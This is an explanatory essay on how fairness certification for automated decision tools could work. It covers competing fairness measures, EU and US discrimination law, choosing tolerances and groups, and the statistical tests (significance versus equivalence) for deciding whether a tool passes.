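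Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, which is called predictive parity. Both claims were true, which was possible because 51% of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. Equalising the false alarm rates while keeping predictive parity would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity.

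Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a score. They considered three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the women who score 70% are qualified, and likewise for men. The second is that qualified women and qualified men have the same average score, and the third is that unqualified women and unqualified men do too. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

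Allowing a tolerance avoids the conflict only in some cases. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. If 45 of the 100 women were qualified instead of 20, the same tool would have a gap of 3.5 points in selection rates and about 2 points in predictive parity, so a certificate with a tolerance of 10 points could require every measure at once. An assessor should therefore look at the base rates before arguing about measures.

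### What discrimination law requires

With very few exceptions, EU law forbids direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a police force that required recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule did not mention sex but excluded far more women than men, and the EU's Court of Justice treated it as indirect discrimination.

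It can be hard to tell whether software discriminates directly or indirectly. Amazon developed an experimental screening tool that marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess team" or the names of women's colleges. Amazon says it never used the tool. If it had done so in Europe, a court might have called this indirect discrimination, or direct discrimination on the ground that attending a women's college is inseparable from being a woman. The difference matters because the company could have tried to justify indirect discrimination.

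None of the five measures can establish direct discrimination, because they compare only the tool's results, not how it reached them. A tool could deduct points for "women's chess team" and still invite 30% of each sex if something else in the CVs offset the deduction. A better check is counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision would have been the same if the same applicant had belonged to another group. An assessor can try to test this by changing the name on a CV, but would also have to change the clubs, colleges and career breaks that hint at the applicant's sex.

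Comparing rates is more useful for indirect discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court of Justice considered a rule that protected workers against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. It said the "best approach" was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the condition with the same proportions of women. Wachter and colleagues call this the Court's "gold standard", but found that judges often depart from it. In one case about part-time work, the Court looked only at the disadvantaged group, 87% of whom were women.

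That shortcut works badly for minorities. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees that makes a decision harming all 10 Black employees. If the decision also harms 10 white employees, Black people are no longer a majority of those harmed, and a judge who looks only at the people harmed may see nothing wrong. Comparing rates reveals the problem, because the decision harmed 100% of Black employees and 10% of white ones.

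Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence in cases about automated decisions. For applicants with the same characteristics R, it compares the share of women among those rejected, D_R, with their share among those invited, A_R. A disparity exists if

D_R > A_R,

which is the same as saying that women have a lower selection rate than men with those characteristics. This looks at both the winners and the losers, as *Seymour-Smith* recommends, and leaves room for a legitimate explanation.

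The result then depends heavily on R. Suppose 200 of 400 women and 40 of 400 men have taken a career break, and the tool invites 40% of applicants without a break and 10% of those with one. It therefore invites 25% of the women and 37% of the men overall. If the provider conditions on career breaks, the gap is zero, even though a court would want to examine the penalty for breaks. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) warn that conditioning on a stand-in for a protected characteristic can hide a disparity. They compare the choice of R to the legal question of whether a disadvantage is justified.

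Weerts and colleagues doubt that meeting any fairness measure or threshold can amount to compliance with the law. The Court rarely relies on statistics, has set no consistent threshold and judges each disadvantage in its context. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) likewise places the ban on indirect discrimination closer to a flexible "standard" than to a "rule". A court may find that a tool discriminates even if it scores well on a fairness measure, as *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) points out, or accept a large disadvantage because the employer has a good justification.

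This disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Wachter and colleagues also say that only courts can decide whether a disparity is illegal. They want judges to have the same kind of evidence in each case, which a certificate could provide.

The structure of the law also suggests which evidence a certificate should include. A court first asks whether a group suffers a particular disadvantage. Selection rates are the natural evidence for that, and a certificate that reported only equalised odds would omit them. Grazioso and colleagues note that a statistical disparity can shift the burden of proof to the accused. They add that the legal definition covers a disadvantage that a practice *would* cause, so an assessor can look for one before anybody has suffered it. Once a disadvantage is established, the court asks whether it is justified, and conditional selection rates and equal opportunity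 become relevant.

### Who should choose the measure?

If legislators wrote one measure into the law, every provider would know the test in advance, and employers could compare certificates. But a measure that suits recruitment can be unsuitable elsewhere. Grazioso and colleagues point out that a diagnostic program should not find a disease equally often in women and men if one sex has it more often. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

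Demographic parity could also cause legal trouble in recruitment. The quickest way to equalise selection rates is to set a lower pass mark for women. But the Court of Justice has allowed only flexible quotas, not automatic ones, so Weerts and colleagues think such adjustments might be unlawful. A provider may not simply invite fewer men either, because the Court has held that equality generally requires giving the disadvantaged group what the favoured group already has.

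The draft bias standard lets the provider choose the measure, which avoids a single rule for all uses. The provider knows the product best and can choose a measure that suits its use. But the provider can also try several measures and report the most flattering, which Meding calls "fairness hacking" (*It's complicated*, 2025). The provider in the example would report equalised odds, with a gap of zero, and leave out the 21-point gap in selection rates. Requiring a written justification would not stop this, because there are respectable arguments for equalised odds.

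A regulator could also choose the measures for each sector. In *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness*, Deck, Müller and colleagues (2024) reject a single measure for all uses, recommend matching measures to the social context and call for guidance from institutions with democratic legitimacy. For recruitment, a regulator could set how much selection rates may differ between groups of applicants for the same type of job. It could list the other characteristics providers may condition on, and require them to publish the overall selection rates and the results for equal opportunity. Providers would then have much less room to pick a convenient measure.

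This seems the most workable approach, though a single sector can include cases as different as hiring surgeons and hiring warehouse staff, and a regulator would need to revise its list as tools change. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), the legal scholars Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer expect any binding content for fairness under the AI Act to come from harmonised standards, or from duties framed in terms such as non-discrimination. For now, the draft standard is therefore the most obvious place to set out sector-specific measures.

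### Which groups to compare

Legally protected characteristics are a starting point for choosing which groups to test. In employment, EU directives prohibit discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services such as loans, they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. The EU Charter's list is longer. The directives do not cover poverty, so a tool that marks down applicants from poor districts may be lawful under them unless it also disadvantages a protected group, such as an ethnic minority.

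An assessor also has to decide how finely to divide each group. If a tool invites 30% of the ethnic majority, 40% of one minority and 20% of another equally large one, comparing the majority with everyone else shows no gap. Grazioso and colleagues criticise this habit of reducing everything to two categories, and it is just as misleading for decisions. Suppose a tool invites 35% of men and puts 5% on a reserve list, but invites 20% of women and puts 20% on the list. Counting the reserve list as a favourable decision makes both rates 40%.

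Testing one characteristic at a time can miss larger gaps between combinations of characteristics. In the next example, 100 people in each combination of sex and age apply for a job, and the table gives the percentage that the tool invites.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | 36% | 38% |
| 50 and over | 36% | 22% | 29% |
| All ages | 38% | 29% | |

With a tolerance of 10 points, the tool passes on sex and on age, with a gap of 9 points on each. But older women are 18 points behind younger men and 14 points behind both younger women and older men. Researchers call it "fairness gerrymandering" when a tool passes for each characteristic separately but fails badly for a combination. *Gender Shades*, a well-known study of commercial face analysis systems by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that the systems did worst on darker-skinned women.

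EU law offers weak protection against discrimination on combined grounds. In *Parris*, which concerned age and sexual orientation, the Court of Justice found that there could be no combined discrimination if the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground alone. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes such cases as an existing weakness of EU equality law that AI systems reinforce. A provider could cite *Parris* as a reason not to test older women as a separate group. But the Court remains free to take a different view later, and an assessor who already has each applicant's sex and age needs no further data to test that group.

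However, testing every combination of protected characteristics is impractical. Even with only two categories for each of the six characteristics protected in employment, there are 64 groups. A sample of 800 applicants would average 12 or 13 people per group, so some groups would show large gaps by chance. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a group separately if there was convincing reason to suspect bias against it before anyone looked at the statistics. For recruitment, a regulator could name a few such combinations, including older women, and let providers add others before testing.

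### When the records are biased

Equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity all depend on knowing who is qualified. For a CV-screening tool, that information usually comes from past hiring decisions or managers' ratings. If managers underrated women, the test will contain the same mistake as the training data.

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, 20 women were recorded as qualified. Suppose 40 of the women really were qualified, and managers had wrongly marked down half of them. The tool invites 16 of the 20 women recorded as qualified. If it invites the other 20 at the same rate as everyone else recorded as unqualified, it invites two of them. In total, it invites 18 of the 40 qualified women, or 45%, compared with 80% of the qualified men. The true gap in equal opportunity is therefore 35 percentage points, although the gap measured from the records is zero.

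Chouldechova raised the same concern about her own data. Courts want to know who reoffends, but the records contain only people the police caught. In 2015, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, a test based on these records can be misleading.

Demographic parity does not have this problem, because it does not depend on qualifications. Providers therefore have a strong reason to report selection rates even when they prefer another measure. Weerts and colleagues point out that each measure contains an assumption. Choosing equalised odds means accepting that the recorded differences justify unequal results, whereas choosing demographic parity means rejecting that justification, either because the records are wrong or because they reflect an injustice. Biased records also weaken an employer's defence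 that its tool is accurate, since the tool may only be reproducing the judgements of the managers who underrated women.

More data of the same kind cannot show which assumption is right. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations people would judge very differently can produce identical statistics on decisions, groups and recorded outcomes. The 24 invitations to women are the same whether 20 or 40 of the women were really qualified. To find out, an assessor has to examine how the employer produced its records. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) therefore includes biased labels among the problems a data profile should cover. As one check, the assessor can have several experienced recruiters rate a sample of old applications without knowing the applicants' names or sex, then compare their ratings with the employer's records.

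## How large a difference between groups may a certified system show?

Once a provider has chosen a measure and the groups to compare, it still needs a limit on the difference between them. The figures usually cited come from American guidance on employment tests, a US Supreme Court judgment and a draft Colorado rule for life insurers. All three were meant for deciding when a difference deserved a closer look, not whether a product may go on sale.

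### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination in the United States. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied the law to a company that required applicants to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement was closely related to the work, and both excluded more Black applicants than white ones. The Court ruled that such a practice can be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Americans call this disparate-impact liability, and it resembles the European ban on indirect discrimination.

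In 1978 four federal agencies set a numerical threshold for the idea in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of "adverse impact", and a higher one generally is not (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The CV-screening tool that invites 30% of women and 35% of men has a ratio of 0.86. Its ratio would be below 0.8 if it invited fewer than 28% of the women.

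A difference smaller than the rule's threshold can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference might not count if it is based on small numbers.

An employer may keep using a test that fails the rule if a validation study shows that the test is related to job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of study and 19 and 25 for the two others. An employer whose ratio stays above 0.8 can avoid this work, so a rule of thumb for investigators also serves as a target for employers.

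### The federal retreat

The four-fifths rule was still federal guidance in the summer of 2026, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency mainly responsible for it, was trying to get rid of it. In 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* had discussed how the existing requirements might apply to AI selection tools. In 2025, President Trump ordered the government to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC stopped investigating such cases. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the agency's new enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI in hiring.

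On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that liability for a disparity alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. For example, the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. Rather than risk a lawsuit over disparate impact, the city discarded the results because of the race of those who had passed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was itself illegal discrimination.

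Any regulator who sets a tolerance on selection rates has to deal with this objection, because the quickest way to move a ratio from 0.75 to 0.80 is to add points to one group's scores. But under the opinion, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose was to alter the racial balance. A vendor that stopped using applicants' postcodes in order to invite more Black applicants would then be breaking the law, even if postcodes predicted nothing about performance. This is hard to reconcile with another part of the opinion, under which an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, because dropping useless postcodes is such an alternative.

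The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring point out. In July the EEOC announced that it plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines. It expects to take final action in November 2026 and the change to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

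Rescission would change less than it seems to. Employers would mainly lose the government's assurance about how to defend a test. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. The rule was never binding legislation, because the EEOC can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as EEOC (2026) acknowledges. Rejected applicants and state agencies can still sue, other federal agencies can keep their own reading of the Guidelines, and courts may still find the Guidelines persuasive. Some states and cities also have their own requirements. New York City's audit law, for example, requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum.

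### Two or three standard deviations

The second American number comes from a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The government had accused a school district near St Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. The district had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. The Court compared this with the number expected if the district had hired without regard to race, and measured the shortfall in standard deviations, the usual unit for chance variation. It said that with large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" casts doubt on the explanation that hiring was race-neutral.

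If p is the share of Black teachers among qualified teachers in the area, the expected number among n hires is np, and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). The parties disagreed about p. With the city of St Louis included, p was 15.4%, the expected number was 62 and the standard deviation was 7.3, so the district was 6.5 standard deviations short. Without the city, p was 5.7% and the expected number was 23, so the district was only 1.7 standard deviations short. The Court sent the case back for a decision on the right comparison. The choice of area mattered more than the choice between a limit of two or three standard deviations, because the shortfall exceeded both limits with the city included and neither without it.

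Even so, "two or three" standard deviations is a wide range. Chance alone produces a deviation of more than two, in either direction, about once in 22 trials, and of more than three about once in 370.

The more serious problem is that standard deviations measure the strength of the evidence for a gap, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. With 400 applicants of each sex, selection rates of 30% and 35% are 1.5 standard deviations apart. With 4,000 of each, the same rates are almost five standard deviations apart, though the tool is no less fair. With 100,000 of each, a gap of one percentage point would also be almost five standard deviations. If the *Hazelwood* rule set the tolerance, a provider that tested its system on more people would be more likely to fail with the same gap.

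### Colorado's five points

Colorado's insurance regulator tried to combine the two ideas by asking first whether a difference is real and then whether it is large. A 2021 state law forbids insurers from discriminating unfairly through outside data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, or through algorithms that use such data. In September 2023, the regulator published a draft rule on how life insurers should test for this discrimination (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers*, 2023).

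Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, an insurer would first estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address. It would then compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants. The comparison could allow for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. The insurer would have to investigate further only if a difference was statistically significant at the 5% level and was at least five percentage points.

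The margin for premiums was instead relative, at 5% above the average for all policies. That average includes the group being tested, which reduces the measured difference. If a group holds 40% of the policies and pays 7% more than everyone else, it pays about 4% more than the average, so the insurer could stop testing there too.

The five-point and 5% margins thus triggered a second, far stricter test. The insurer would build two statistical models of its decisions, one with race and ethnicity among the variables and one without, and compare the weight each model gave to every piece of outside data. If the weight of any such variable differed between the models, the draft deemed that variable unfairly discriminatory and required the insurer to fix the problem. Taken literally, this test allowed no difference at all, even though adding a variable to a model nearly always changes the other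 weights a little.

Colorado has not adopted the rule. By July 2024 the industry had written its own draft, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) commented on it. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the bulletin that the regulator reissued on 10 June 2026 confirms that no testing standards exist yet. Until they do, insurers need not describe any quantitative testing in their annual reports. A separate regulation on governance and risk management does apply, and it now covers car and health insurers as well. It requires insurers to manage the risk of discrimination, although Colorado has set no numerical threshold for it.

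### No number in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice has not set a number, though it had the opportunity in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a British case on unfair dismissal. In 1985, when the rule began, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met its condition of two years' employment. The Court said these figures did not appear to show that a "considerably smaller" percentage of women qualified. It added that a smaller disparity could also be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period, and left the decision to the British courts.

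The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the case in 2000. A majority found that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but accepted the government's justification for the rule. An assessor deriving a tolerance from the case would have to explain why a gap of 8.5 points seemed too small to the European Court of Justice but was large enough for the majority in the House of Lords.

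### Ratios and differences disagree

Different thresholds often give conflicting results. The figures in *Seymour-Smith*, for example, would satisfy the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 0.89, but the difference between the groups exceeds Colorado's threshold of five percentage points.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Gap | Second group's rejection rate, as a multiple of the first's |
|---|---|---|---|
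| 10% and 7% | 0.70 | 3 points | 1.03 |
| 35% and 30% (the CV-screening tool) | 0.86 | 5 points | 1.08 |
| 77.4% and 68.9% (*Seymour-Smith*) | 0.89 | 8.5 points | 1.38 |
| 90% and 75% | 0.83 | 15 points | 2.5 |

A tool that selects 10% of one group and 7% of another fails the four-fifths rule but meets a five-point limit on the gap. A tool that selects 90% and 75% passes the four-fifths rule, although the gap is 15 points and it rejects the second group two and a half times as often as the first.

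If the favoured group's selection rate is s, the four-fifths rule allows a gap of up to 0.2s, which is 2 percentage points when s is 10% and 18 points when s is 90%. The rule is stricter than a five-point limit when s is below 25% and more lenient when s is above it. A fixed limit works badly when a tool selects very few people, because an employer could invite 4% of men and no women and still meet a five-point limit.

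The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on whether the assessor counts acceptances or rejections. The gap is the same either way. The ratio of selection rates describes the disadvantage well for a job that few applicants get, but the ratio of rejection rates is more informative for life insurance, where refusals are rare. The gap shows how many people are affected, and a gap of 15 percentage points means 150 more rejections per 1,000 applicants. A certificate can give all these figures, and a regulator could set limits on two of them.

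Both measures also depend on how selective the employer is. Suppose the tool scores each applicant, men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, and women score a quarter of a standard deviation lower on average. If the employer sets the cut-off to invite 10% of the men, 6.3% of the women are invited, a ratio of 0.63 and a gap of about 4 percentage points. If half of the men are invited, so are 40% of the women, a ratio of 0.80 and a gap of about 10 points. If 90% of the men are invited, so are 85% of the women, a ratio of 0.94 and a gap of about 5 points.

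A provider could therefore earn a certificate by testing its software at a lenient cut-off, and an employer could then use it at a strict one and get a ratio far below 0.8. The certificate needs to state the range of cut-offs it covers. It also covers only one stage of hiring. If the tool and the interviews that follow each have a ratio of 0.85, women's overall chance of a job is 72% of men's.

### One number for everyone?

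A single tolerance would let vendors know the limit before they start developing a product, and let employers assume that two certificates mean the same thing. The draft European bias standard lets providers set their own tolerances. One tool could therefore be certified with a limit of 5 points and another with a limit of 25, and applicants would not be able to tell them apart.

How much a given difference between groups matters depends on the sector's usual selection rates and the harm an error does. A gap of five percentage points is large for an employer that invites 8% of applicants and modest for one that invites 60%. A person whom a screening tool wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, while someone whose benefits an algorithm wrongly stops may be unable to pay the rent. This is a strong reason to set tolerances by sector, where a regulator can take both factors into account.

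The main argument against sector tolerances is that they are hard to produce. Five years after Colorado passed its law, its regulator had not settled on a test even for life insurance. The EU would need tolerances for recruitment, credit, education and the other uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. It had to postpone the Act's duties partly because much more general standards were late.

Any fixed limit also gives providers a reason to stop improving once they meet it. A provider whose tool invites 35% of men could raise the women's rate to 28% and stop there, though a little more work might have brought it to 33%. Among 100,000 women, that difference is 5,000 invitations. Requiring providers to publish the measured gap would help, since employers could then choose the tool with the smaller gap. A certifier could also treat the limit as a minimum standard and require providers to search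 for an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap, even when their product already meets the limit. This requirement would borrow from the final step of an American disparate-impact case, in which the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

### The price in accuracy

How strict a tolerance should be also depends on the drawbacks of meeting it. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women were qualified, and the tool invited 45 men and 24 women. Suppose the provider narrows the gap by lowering the cut-off for women. If the scores of qualified and unqualified applicants follow bell curves of equal width, the results are roughly as follows.

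| Largest gap allowed | Women invited | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (actual gap 21 points) | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 points | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| 5 points | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| 0 points | 45 | 19 | 26 |

Reducing the gap to 10 points gives interviews to two more qualified women and nine more unqualified ones. Closing the remaining 10 points gives interviews to only one more qualified woman and another nine unqualified ones. How much harm the same tolerance does depends on the sector. For an employer, the extra interviews with unqualified candidates take some hours of a recruiter's time. If the tool approved loans, the equivalent mistakes would be loans that people could not repay, which would hurt the borrowers as well as the bank.

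These figures probably overstate the number of added errors where the records are unreliable. If managers had wrongly marked down half of the qualified women, a quarter of the 80 women recorded as unqualified would be qualified, and some of the apparent mistakes would be correct decisions. The figures are also based on the crudest remedy, a separate cut-off for women, which may be unlawful. A provider that finds better evidence of women's ability might reduce both the gap and the errors. The 2021 proposal from Turin called for a limit on how much accuracy a provider may give up for fairness. Such a limit would be useful only with reliable records, and a provider allowed to set its own might use it as an excuse for doing nothing.

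### Could a public authority set the limit?

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority should set the limit instead of developers. The authority first fixes the acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must work. A technical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the system is certified only if that bound is no higher than δ. They model the scheme on aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl argue that engineers cannot derive such a number, just as they cannot derive a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility.

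They illustrate the second stage with a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The test takes a photograph that the system has classified correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, with added glare, scratches or noise. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. It fits a normal curve to these values, after transforming them if necessary, and uses it to estimate how often the system would misclassify an altered copy. It then averages the estimates over many photographs and adds a margin of error.

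That margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent measurements between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is too low by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Levy and Perl say this lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance. But their own target, one in a billion with 99% confidence, would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs, which no one could collect. Fairness tolerances are far coarser. About 920 applicants from one group are enough to be 99% confident that the group's selection rate is not underestimated by 5 points or more.

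Levy and Perl state that their framework does not address fairness, but its division of labour would also work well for fairness. The authority would announce the tolerance before anyone tested a product, people affected by the product could challenge that tolerance, and a second assessor could repeat the test against the same number.

The technical stage carries over much less well. It measures whether small changes to an input alter the output, which is closer to checking whether swapping the name on a CV changes a tool's decision than to comparing selection rates. A tool could be perfectly stable and still invite 20% of women and 40% of men. An overall failure rate can also hide a disparity. If a braking system misses 1% of adults on foot and 11% of wheelchair users, who make up a tenth of the people it meets, it misses 2% overall. It would pass with δ at 2%, even though it is eleven times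 as likely to miss a wheelchair user as an adult on foot.

A gap between groups is also harder to judge than a car's failure rate. Everyone agrees that a car should not hit a pedestrian, so a lower rate is always better. But a gap can exist without any single rejection being a mistake, and narrowing it on one measure can widen it on another. An authority would therefore have to fix not only δ but also the measure, the groups, the pool of applicants, the range of cut-offs, and whether the limit is a ratio or a number of points. It would also have to make clear that meeting the limit does not excuse discrimination, just as a driver who keeps to the speed limit can still be guilty of careless driving.

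Another weakness, seen in the United States, is that a government can withdraw a limit or never finish writing it. An authority still seems a better choice than the provider, because it has no product to sell and must answer to the public. As a workable compromise, the authority could set an outer limit for each sector and the provider could declare a stricter one where it can, much as *Governance-as-Code* proposed an externally set minimum for the provider's own targets. In the EU, the Commission could set such limits through common specifications.

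## Which statistical test should decide, and at what confidence level?

An assessor who has a measure, a list of groups and a tolerance still needs a rule for deciding from a sample whether a tool passes. Suppose the CV-screening tool invites 30% of men and 27% of women, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. Depending on the rule and the sample size, the result can be a pass, a fail or inconclusive.

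### Comparing the estimate with the tolerance

The simplest rule ignores chance. If d is the measured gap and ε the tolerance,

pass if |d| ≤ ε.

Here d is 3 points, so the tool passes, whether the assessor tested it on 100 applicants or 100,000. Lo, Datta and Salami (2024) write in *Bringing practical statistical science to AI and predictive model fairness testing* that fairness testing largely works this way. They object that the measured gap is only an estimate, so a tool close to the limit in a small sample may pass or fail by luck. A tool whose true gap is exactly 5 points passes about half the time.

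### Testing for any gap at all

A significance test takes chance into account. Its presumption, the null hypothesis, is that the true gap is zero, and the alternative is that it is not. The usual version for selection rates is the two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people, and p the selection rate of both groups together. At the 5% level, the assessor reports a violation if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

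With 1,000 people per group, z is 1.49. If there were no true gap, chance would produce one at least this large about 14% of the time (a p-value of 0.14), so the assessor reports no violation. With 10,000 people per group and the same selection rates, z is 4.70 and the p-value is about three in a million. The assessor now reports a violation, although the measured gap is still 3 points, below the tolerance.

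The z-test relies on an approximation that is poor in small samples. Suppose a tool invites 7 of 12 men and 2 of 12 women. The z-test gives a p-value of 0.035, a violation. Fisher's exact test instead takes the nine invitations as given and counts the ways of distributing them. If chance alone decided, the probability that exactly k would go to women is

C(12, k) × C(12, 9 − k) / C(24, 9),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The probabilities for two, one and no women add up to 0.045. Counting equally lopsided results in the women's favour doubles this to 0.089, so Fisher's test finds no violation. In large samples the two tests nearly agree. For the 2,000 applicants above, Fisher's test gives about 0.15.

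In a permutation test, a computer shuffles the labels "man" and "woman" among the applicants thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. For selection rates, the result matches Fisher's test apart from random variation from the shuffling. The test also works for measures that have no convenient formula. However, Tang, Xie and colleagues point out in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) that it assumes the data follow the same distribution in both groups. That is a strong assumption for a measure such as predictive parity. If half of the men but only a fifth of the women are qualified, the labels are not interchangeable, and the test can report violations too often or too rarely.

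### Testing whether the gap is small enough

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true gap is at least as large as the tolerance, in one direction or the other. The tool passes only if the data contradict that assumption. Medical researchers have used such tests for decades, for example to show that a new formulation of a drug delivers nearly the same dose to the body as the old one.

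The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests. At the 5% level, the tool passes if both

(d − ε)/SE < −1.645 and (d + ε)/SE > 1.645,

where SE is the standard error, √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). The first condition rules out that women are 5 points or more behind men, and the second that men are 5 points or more behind women.

With 1,000 people per group, the standard error is 2.0 points and the two values are −0.99 and 3.96. Only the second condition holds, so the tool does not pass. With 10,000 per group, the values are −3.13 and 12.5, and the tool passes easily.

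An assessor can get the same verdict from a confidence interval. Campbell and Gustafson (2020) explain in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that a tool passes at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval fits within the tolerance on both sides. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end, and the true gap can exceed the tolerance at only one end. With 1,000 people per group, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 6.3 points, which includes gaps above the tolerance. With 10,000 per group, it runs from about 2 to 4 points.

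| Rule | 1,000 people per group | 10,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Bare comparison | Pass | Pass |
| Significance test | No violation found | Violation |
| Equivalence test | Compliance not shown | Pass |

The significance test and the equivalence test disagree on both samples, although both are calculated correctly. The sample with 10,000 people per group shows that there is almost certainly a gap and that it is almost certainly below 5 points. If the law tolerates gaps of up to 5 points, a certificate should depend only on whether the gap is within that limit.

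### Who has to prove what

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats the null hypothesis as a legal presumption, so whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. In a significance test, an auditor or regulator has to prove that the tool is unfair, while in an equivalence test the provider has to prove that any unfairness is within the tolerance. A bare comparison, with no statistical test, doesn't place the burden of proof on either side.

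The choice of test affects how much data providers have reason to supply. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 30% and 20%, a gap of twice the tolerance. A z-test misses this gap about 79% of the time with 50 people per group, about 63% with 100, and less than 0.1% with 1,000. A provider that knows its tool exceeds the tolerance therefore has a reason to submit as few records as the rules allow. Under an equivalence test, that provider gains nothing from a small sample, and a provider whose tool is within the tolerance has a reason to collect a large one.

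Some recent methods still use the weaker basis for certification. Tang, Xie and colleagues propose a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence interval for the gap contains zero. Their way of calculating the interval makes no assumption about the shape of the data and runs much faster than methods based on repeated resampling. But the CV-screening tool would pass this rule when tested on 1,000 people per group and fail it when tested on 10,000.

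The wording of a law can cause the same problem. New York City's audit law for hiring software, discussed in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, calls for a "statistically significant" audit without specifying whether the test should presume that the tool complies. If the test presumes compliance, an employer has little reason to release more than the minimum of data. More data also cannot make the result significant for a tool that complies, because a significance test can reject its presumption but never confirm it.

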